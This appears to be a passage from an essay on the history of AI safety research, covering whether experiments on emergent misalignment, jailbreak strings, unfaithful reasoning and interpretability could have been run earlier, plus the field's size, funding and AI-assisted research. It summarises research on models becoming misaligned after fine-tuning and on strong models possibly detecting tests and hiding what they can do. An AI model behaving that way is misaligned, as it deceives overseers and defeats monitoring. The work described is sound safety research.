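Much of the difference comes from training. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of text, roughly 10 billion tokens, while Alibaba trained the Qwen2.5 family on up to 18 trillion tokens. If the smallest model was trained on all of them, its training took about 5 × 10²² arithmetic operations, around a sixth of the number used for GPT-3. A single top data-centre graphics card from 2019, running at a third of its top speed, would have taken about 40 years to do this. A model this small takes little compute to run, but no university group could have trained it in 2019.

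Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, estimate that the size an open model needs for a given level of performance has halved about every 3.3 months since 2023. Factual knowledge seems to be an exception. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports that, across 100 open models, the amount of it at a given size did not measurably increase between 2023 and 2026. So a small modern model reasons and follows instructions much better than an old one of the same size, but it may not know many more facts. Working out when an experiment first became possible therefore requires knowing whether it depends on factual knowledge or on these other abilities. Emergent misalignment seems to depend mostly on the ability to give coherent answers that reveal an attitude. Haseeb and Tahir, for example, counted an answer as misaligned only if it was also coherent.

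GPT-2 often fails that requirement. It also had little good behaviour to lose, because nobody had trained it to be a helpful assistant. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that started out better aligned worsened more, though they caution that such models may be more sensitive to any further training. A researcher in 2019 could have trained GPT-2 on sensible answers first and on bad medical advice afterwards. Nobody knows whether the bad advice would have spread to other subjects, but GPT-2 is still free to download, and a test would take a few hours on one graphics card. As with subliminal learning, even a clear success would show only that the effect could have been demonstrated in 2019, not that anyone would have discovered it then, since Betley's group found it by accident in a much stronger model.

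### Whether results on weak models carry over

An early experiment on a weak model is much more useful if its result also holds for strong ones, as some have. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too small for people to notice could make an image classifier mislabel a picture. Researchers have since found similar weaknesses in almost every kind of neural network, and training on such examples is still the main partial defence. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues found strings of text that made small open chatbots comply with harmful requests. The same strings worked on several companies' much larger chatbots, though rarely on Claude 2. Researchers also saw overoptimization in Atari games and later in language models.

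Trends with model size have been less reliable. Lanham's group found that reasoning became less faithful as models grew beyond 13 billion weights. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) reports that the decline began below 7 billion in the Llama 2 family and at about 1 billion in another comparison. It also found that Lanham's measure closely followed accuracy, which makes it doubtful that the measure captures faithfulness at all. *Lie to Me* (2026) compares 12 newer models trained to reason at length and finds almost no relation between size and faithfulness. Two models with 32 billion weights scored 56.3% and 81.0%. Because a language model judged faithfulness in that study, the results don't strictly contradict Lanham's. But there is little reason to be confident that choosing a smaller model would have produced more honest reasoning.

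Research on emergent misalignment gives two more reasons for caution. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study of models with 1 to 32 billion weights in which larger models tended to be less misaligned, though the trend was not statistically significant. When they included models of up to 671 billion weights, the trend reversed. They also cite evidence from small models that a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of its weights for each token, protects against emergent misalignment. But both open models that consistently became misaligned after training on insecure code had that design.

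A result can even fail to carry over between two versions of one model. Earlier work had found that models trained on different kinds of bad advice share a direction in their activations that corresponds to misalignment. Haseeb and Tahir also found that their three versions all relied on the same three attention heads, which are parts of a transformer that move information between words. Restoring the original outputs of five heads in the version trained on financial advice cut misaligned answers from 50.7% to 12.5%. But all three versions were trained on advice. Li and colleagues compared a model trained on medical advice with the same model trained on insecure code, and found that their misalignment directions had almost nothing in common. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical version made it more misaligned.

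In these examples, findings that an effect exists have carried over to stronger models better than claims about how the effect changes with model size or which remedy works. This would make sense if weak and strong models can share a flaw for the same basic reason, while its severity depends on many details. The examples are too few and too well known to establish a rule.

Biologists' success in studying bacteria doesn't settle the matter either, because they already knew a lot about larger organisms and could check which findings applied to them. Somebody who had studied only bacteria might have wrongly concluded that larger organisms also reproduce by dividing in two. A safety researcher in 2019 was closer to that position, because there were no strong models to check findings against.

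A more basic objection is that a strong model might detect a test and change its behaviour. Trends from models that can't do this won't predict when it starts. The forum post *AIs at the current capability level may be important for future safety* accepts that research on today's models is mostly less valuable than later research on stronger ones will be, but gives two reasons to keep working with weaker models.

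The strongest models that people can trust not to plot against them may turn out to be no more capable than today's. Researchers would need those models to monitor stronger ones and to serve as an honest baseline in experiments. For example, if ability rises steadily across trusted models and then unexpectedly levels off in a stronger one, the stronger model may be hiding what it can do.

The other is the computing power that experiments use. Researchers' time limits most safety work now, but if AI systems take over the research, computing power could become the main constraint. The post gives the example of an experiment that runs a large model a million times and takes 1,000 runs of an AI researcher to set up. If ten times as much planning produced an equally useful version on a model that needs a hundredth of the computing power, the total would fall from about 1,001,000 runs to the equivalent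 of 20,000. This saves nothing if the small version gives the wrong answer, so the post favours techniques that have a clear reason to work at any level of ability. However, the weak models it discusses are recent chatbots, which are much closer to the frontier than GPT-2 is.

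## The size, funding and fashions of the field

Technical AI safety had perhaps 30 full-time researchers in 2017 and 50 in 2020. This shortage of people is the obvious explanation for why nobody ran some experiments that the models of the time were good enough for. But the experiments were small, so it also matters what those researchers were doing instead.

### Counting the researchers

The most detailed counts are by Stephen McAleese. His *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) defines AI safety as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, which leaves out subjects such as bias and self-driving cars. McAleese listed research groups, estimated their staff from web pages, publications and LinkedIn, and counted two half-time researchers as one. He estimated that there were 277 technical researchers, with a range of 99 to 558. His update, *AI Safety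 Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), gives 604 technical researchers at 67 active groups, plus about 500 people in policy, governance and advocacy.

| Year | Technical researchers | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | at most 30 | recollection of someone active at the time |
| 2017 | about 30 | Benjamin Todd of the careers charity 80,000 Hours |
| 2020 | about 50 | the news site Vox |
| 2021 | fewer than 100 | a conference-style presentation |
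| 2022 | 277 | McAleese's count |
| 2025 | 604 | McAleese's count |

The rows don't form a proper series, because different people used different definitions. Even McAleese's two totals differ in coverage. The 2022 total includes about 80 people outside the listed groups, such as independent researchers and graduate students, but the later list has no general entry for them. Readers also thought the 2025 figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were too low. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that probably around 1,000 people work on alignment and control.

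The 2025 analysis also has a chart that goes back to 2010, but the early values are unreliable because the chart assumes that every group has always been its current size. For example, it counts 30 safety researchers at DeepMind in the year the company started. The chart shows about 50 researchers in 2015. A reader who was around then guessed 30 at most, and McAleese agreed that 50 was too high.

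For comparison, about 13,000 people attended NeurIPS, the largest machine-learning conference, in 2019. Todd put the number of researchers working on AI capabilities at more than 100,000 in 2022. McAleese thought the number was far lower if it included only people who advance the state of the art, but still well above the number working on safety. A language model classified nine of the 2,701 papers accepted by the three main machine-learning conferences in 2019 as being about AI safety.

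Estimates of the field's size depend heavily on how AI safety is defined, however. Riedel and Deibel's *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* included a paper only if concern about transformative AI motivated it, and found 92 technical papers for 2019. The Emerging Technology Observatory, which tracks research worldwide, uses a very broad definition. Its *Still a drop in the bucket* counts about 45,000 safety-related articles from 2018 to 2023, or 2% of all AI research. The Observatory's earlier analysis found clusters of safety research on data poisoning, algorithmic fairness and gender bias.

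Thousands of people had the skills to run these experiments, and some had already done parts of the work, for example on word embeddings. Few of them had a safety question to apply those skills to.

### What the money could buy

Funding grew before staff did. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a guest post by Sebastian Farquhar, covers organisations that explicitly worked to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence. They spent $1.75 million in 2014, $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016, and Farquhar forecast $10.5 million for 2017.

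McAleese's *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* collects later estimates. 80,000 Hours estimated that the effective altruism movement, which supplied most of the donations, spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated $10 million to $50 million for 2020. In 2022 the largest funder, Open Philanthropy, gave about $73 million, and three smaller funds brought the total to over $100 million. Farquhar tried to count money in the year an organisation spent it, while McAleese counted Open Philanthropy's grants in the year they were awarded, even if they covered several years. That difference is too small to explain the growth.

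The experiments needed little money. A training run for the CoinRun agent cost perhaps $100, and an overoptimization study in Atari games would have cost a few thousand dollars in computing. The median safety grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports individuals and small projects, was $23,000. Salaries were the main expense, and experienced people were hard to find at any salary. In 2017 Farquhar urged the field to develop more senior researchers who could take up experimental problems. The shortage continued into 2023, when MATS, a training programme that pairs newcomers with mentors, had 460 applicants for about 60 places, although it cost less than $1 million to run. McAleese guessed that it lacked mentors.

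If the field grew steadily from 30 researchers in 2017 to 50 in 2020, it had roughly 110 person-years of work available from 2017 to 2019. At two person-years each, a generous estimate for most of them, the six experiments in this history would have taken 12 person-years, or about a ninth of the total. But nobody could have known in advance which six to pick. If only one attempt in five had produced a useful result, getting six would have taken 60 person-years, more than half of the total.

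On these assumptions, the field had enough people to run some of the experiments years earlier, but it would have had to make small experiments on neural networks a high priority, and most of its researchers had other priorities.

### What the few worked on

According to AI Impacts, two institutions did nearly all AI safety work in 2014. The Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford mostly studied broad strategic questions, and MIRI followed a mathematical agenda that "placed little emphasis on deep learning". At the end of 2016 MIRI was still the largest technical group, with seven research fellows. DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, most of whom had just arrived, and OpenAI and Google Brain had about one each.

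The field then began to shift towards experiments. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper from Google Brain, OpenAI and two universities, listed problems that researchers could study in ordinary machine-learning systems. OpenAI and DeepMind began training agents on human preferences. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which also opened in 2016, worked on how a machine could infer what people want from their behaviour. Some of this work was experimental, but in 2018 much of the field's output was still about idealized agents. For example, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that nobody can deduce a person's preferences from their behaviour without assumptions about how that person makes mistakes.

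Rohin Shah's *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* gives a good picture of the field just before GPT-3. Shah drew on about 500 articles and linked to more than 300. The review mainly covers arguments for and against AI risk, the nature of agents and optimization, how to learn human values, and proposals for supervising systems more capable than people. It barely covers interpretability or adversarial examples, which Shah says is because he hadn't been following those fields. So one of the best-read people in alignment was not keeping up with the literature that contained most of what was needed for work on dictionary learning, steering and superposition.

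The review doesn't show exactly how much of the work was theory, because Shah deliberately favoured articles with a conceptual insight over papers that mainly improved a measurement. Riedel and Deibel's classification doesn't separate theory from experiment either, since its technical category includes decision theory and logical uncertainty as well as robustness.

### Why they chose theory

The theorists' oldest reason, as Shah summarizes it, was that a powerful agent will push so hard towards its goal that it produces extreme outcomes, which normal engineering can't handle. Safety might then require something close to a mathematical proof. On this view, we can learn little about a superintelligence from a maze agent that prefers the top-right corner.

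Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI used an analogy in 2018 to argue for basic mathematical research. He imagined people who want to send a rocket to the moon but don't yet understand gravity or orbits. They can't learn where to point a rocket by building better ones, so they first have to work out the basic mathematics, even if it seems to have nothing to do with rockets.

A second reason was the division of labour. MIRI concentrated on mathematics that academics were unlikely to do, and it seemed sensible to leave image classifiers and language models to the thousands of people who already studied them. But safety researchers still had to read what those people found, and few noticed the work of the language researchers who decomposed word embeddings.

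Some researchers also worried that publishing would speed up the development of dangerous AI. In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most new results private by default, so other groups could rarely build on its later work.

People who favoured experiments argued that advanced AI would probably grow out of current machine learning, and that researchers could only find out whether an idea was wrong by working on real systems. Their view now looks closer to the truth, but the evidence for it was much weaker in 2017. The theorists had made a bet about what future AI would be like, and hiring more people with the same beliefs would have produced more theory rather than more experiments.

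### Fashion, and two groups who didn't read each other

Some subjects drew far more experimenters than others. At the three main machine-learning conferences, adversarial robustness was the largest safety topic from 2020 to 2022. Interpretability overtook it in 2023 and is now the largest over the whole period since 2019. Adversarial examples were an attractive research topic because anyone could produce one in seconds, and each new defence gave other groups something to break.

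New methods were also easier to publish than observations. Reviewers can easily judge a paper that beats earlier results on a benchmark, but they may see no contribution in one that describes an odd failure in a small game. In 2017 Chris Olah and others founded an online journal, *Distill*, partly because there was no good place to publish careful explanations of neural networks and researchers got little credit for writing them. Its volunteer editors burned out and stopped publishing in 2021.

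Interpretability researchers split into two communities, as Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe describe in *Mechanistic?* (2024). Natural language processing (NLP) researchers had been studying the insides of their models for years and had their own workshop from 2018. A separate group grew up around Olah's work and the alignment forums and called its work "mechanistic interpretability". In the narrow sense the term means finding the causes of a model's behaviour, but many people use it for anything the second group does. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace this confusion to the social divide, and add that NLP researchers later adopted the label too.

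In a series of forum posts in 2023, Stephen Casper argued that interpretability researchers in AI safety were too isolated from the rest of the field and had reinvented or renamed existing ideas. One of his examples was their work on superposition and on neurons with several meanings, which overlaps with an older literature on "disentangled" representations, in which each unit stands for one factor of the data.

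Interpretability researchers had a reasonable answer on the science. Elhage and colleagues had acknowledged earlier work in their paper, and in May 2023 Olah added a note on how it relates to distributed representations, a 1980s idea in which many neurons together represent one thing. Olah distinguished between a network that describes a red triangle by combining a colour neuron with a shape neuron, and one that represents more features than it has neurons, which requires features to share neurons. The older term covers both cases, so a new word for the second was useful.

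That answers the criticism about renaming better than the criticism about isolation. Reinventing a method may delay work by a few months, and sometimes a fresh start helps. It did more harm when researchers never learned that the ingredients existed, as happened with sparse autoencoders. The isolation was mutual, since language researchers had as little reason to read an alignment forum as alignment researchers had to read about word vectors.

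A lack of tools explains less of why these experiments weren't run. By 2017, PyTorch already let users record and change a language model's activations, and from late 2018 the company Hugging Face offered versions of BERT and then GPT-2 that could be loaded with a few lines of code. TransformerLens, a popular program built on PyTorch for recording and changing activations, came out in 2022, but working without it might have taken a student an extra week or two.

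Closed weights were a bigger obstacle, but mostly after 2020. OpenAI never released GPT-3's weights, and open models of comparable size took about two years to appear. This delayed outside researchers' work on capable language models, but not research on GPT-2, CoinRun or digit classifiers.

### Whether capability created the attention

One objection is that the field could not simply have directed its attention elsewhere, because attention depended on AI capability. People give money and time to a problem when they believe it is real, and before 2020 most machine-learning researchers saw dangerous AI as remote. GPT-3 and then ChatGPT changed that more than any argument had. They attracted funders and new researchers, and gave them model behaviour to ask questions about. In 1993, for example, nobody had a reason to train a toy model of superposition. On this view, the date an experiment became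 feasible marks only when the equipment existed, and people had a reason to run the experiment only once AI became more capable. If AI progress had stopped in 2018, the experiments might never have been run.

McAleese expected something like this in 2022, writing that as AI advances it will "require less imagination to believe that AGI is possible", which makes money easier to raise. The founding dates in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* fit the objection quite well. Of the 69 technical groups in its table, 13 date from before 2020, 26 from 2020 to 2022, and 30 from 2023 or later. The list probably misses some early groups that closed, but the increase is clear. Some groups have direct links to GPT-3. EleutherAI began in July 2020 as an attempt to build an open version of it, and several of Anthropic's founders had worked on it.

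Safety's share of accepted conference papers jumped later. It rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 1.0% in 2022 and 1.5% in 2023, then to 4.2% in 2024 and 8.3% in 2026. The sharp rise started about a year after ChatGPT's release, as one would expect if ChatGPT caused it, given how long papers take to write and publish.

The field grew a good deal before GPT-3. Spending nearly doubled in 2015 and doubled again in 2016, and by 2019 it was perhaps six times the 2016 level. Farquhar dates the growth from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which is mostly philosophical argument, and credits much of the new technical work in 2016 to grants from the Future of Life Institute, to which Elon Musk had given $10 million in 2015. *Timeline of AI safety* adds that Open Philanthropy made AI safety a focus in 2016.

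The wider literature also grew early. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reports that it grew by 315% between 2017 and 2022, with nearly all of that growth coming before ChatGPT. Some of the growth reflects public concern about biased algorithms. Jan Kirchner and colleagues, cited in the comments on *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, found that papers and forum posts specifically on alignment rose from fewer than 20 in 2017 to more than 400 in 2022. Forum posts grew much faster than preprints, so the rise is partly due to a change in where people wrote.

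Funding also depended on donors' fortunes. High cryptocurrency prices brought MIRI a number of donations in 2017, and in 2021 an anonymous cryptocurrency holder gave it $15.6 million. The FTX Future Fund, which depended on a cryptocurrency exchange, started in February 2022, gave roughly $32 million to AI safety by August, and collapsed in November, the month ChatGPT came out.

Progress in AI capabilities could still explain the field's early growth. Deep learning had its breakthrough in image recognition in 2012, DeepMind's Atari agents followed, and AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in March 2016. Bostrom's argument would probably have raised less money in a decade when AI was failing. It is therefore hard to refute the weaker objection that some visible progress was necessary before many people cared. But that much progress had happened by 2016, and the need for it doesn't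 explain why people who already cared didn't run the experiments.

Spending grew by roughly 80% a year between 2016 and 2019, while the number of researchers grew by less than 20% a year, going by the estimates for 2017 and 2020. The number of researchers then rose about fivefold in two years, although some of that jump comes from McAleese's more thorough counting. If the general pattern is right, argument and donations were enough to fund a small field, but impressive models were needed to attract large numbers of researchers.

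If arguments and money had been enough to attract experimenters, a determined funder in 2017 could have got some of these results early by hiring a few people to study small networks. If only striking models attract experimenters, the funder would have struggled to hire them. The history gives some support to the first possibility, because six experiments needed only about a dozen suitable people, and Christiano, Leike and Olah were all working on safety or interpretability by 2017.

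The objection also applies less to the future than to the past, because the people ChatGPT drew to the field have already joined. A pause in AI development might slow the arrival of new people, but those who joined after 2022 would still have their reasons for working on AI safety.

### Whether AI agents can clear the backlog

If good experiments went undone because there were too few people to run them, AI agents that write code and run experiments should help. AI already saves time on some research tasks. The model that classified the conference papers read the titles and abstracts of 55,794 papers, which would take a person about a year of full-time work at two minutes each.

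Research itself is harder to speed up. *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI* describes work on splitting a network's weights into understandable parts, and estimates that better tools around existing models could make this work three to five times as fast as it had been a year earlier. The team spent most of its time training small models with many different settings, studying the charts, guessing what had gone wrong, and changing the settings or the training method. Many agents could each repeat these steps a few times, and the researchers would review the most interesting results. Good ideas would still come mainly from people, but people would waste less time between ideas.

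Two months later the author cut the estimate to between 1.5 and 2 times. The team had moved from toy models to real ones. Training runs that had taken less than an hour now took more than three hours, the results were harder to interpret, and more of the work was thinking about which variant made sense. The original figure still seemed right for the work on toy models.

Both numbers are one person's judgement, and such judgements can be badly wrong. In a randomized trial by the evaluation group METR, 16 experienced programmers using the AI tools of early 2025 believed the tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer. Agents have improved greatly since then, so the trial is weak evidence about current speed, but it is a good reason to prefer measurements to impressions.

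The revision is encouraging for the backlog of neglected experiments. Agents helped most when the models were small, the runs were short and success could be measured as a number, and the neglected experiments were mostly like that. It is easy to check whether a trained agent collected a coin, for example, and checking a digit classifier's accuracy takes seconds. Safety research as a whole may be less suitable. One forecast rated ten research areas on how easily AI could speed them up. Safety areas averaged 5.2 out of 10 and capability areas 6.5, in part because capability research has clearer measures of success. The forecaster was unsure of the weights, and a commenter pointed out that many safety experiments consist of shorter tasks, which favours early automation.

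Extra labour helps only with questions that somebody has asked. Hubinger's list of experiments on learned goals was public for 20 months before the first results appeared, and a modern coding agent could probably have run several of them in a few days. Language models might also help connect fields, since they can search the literature on word embeddings for someone who has never heard of it. Subliminal learning would have been harder to discover, because an agent in 2015 could have trained thousands of digit classifiers without finding it unless someone had thought to give the networks three outputs with no assigned meaning.
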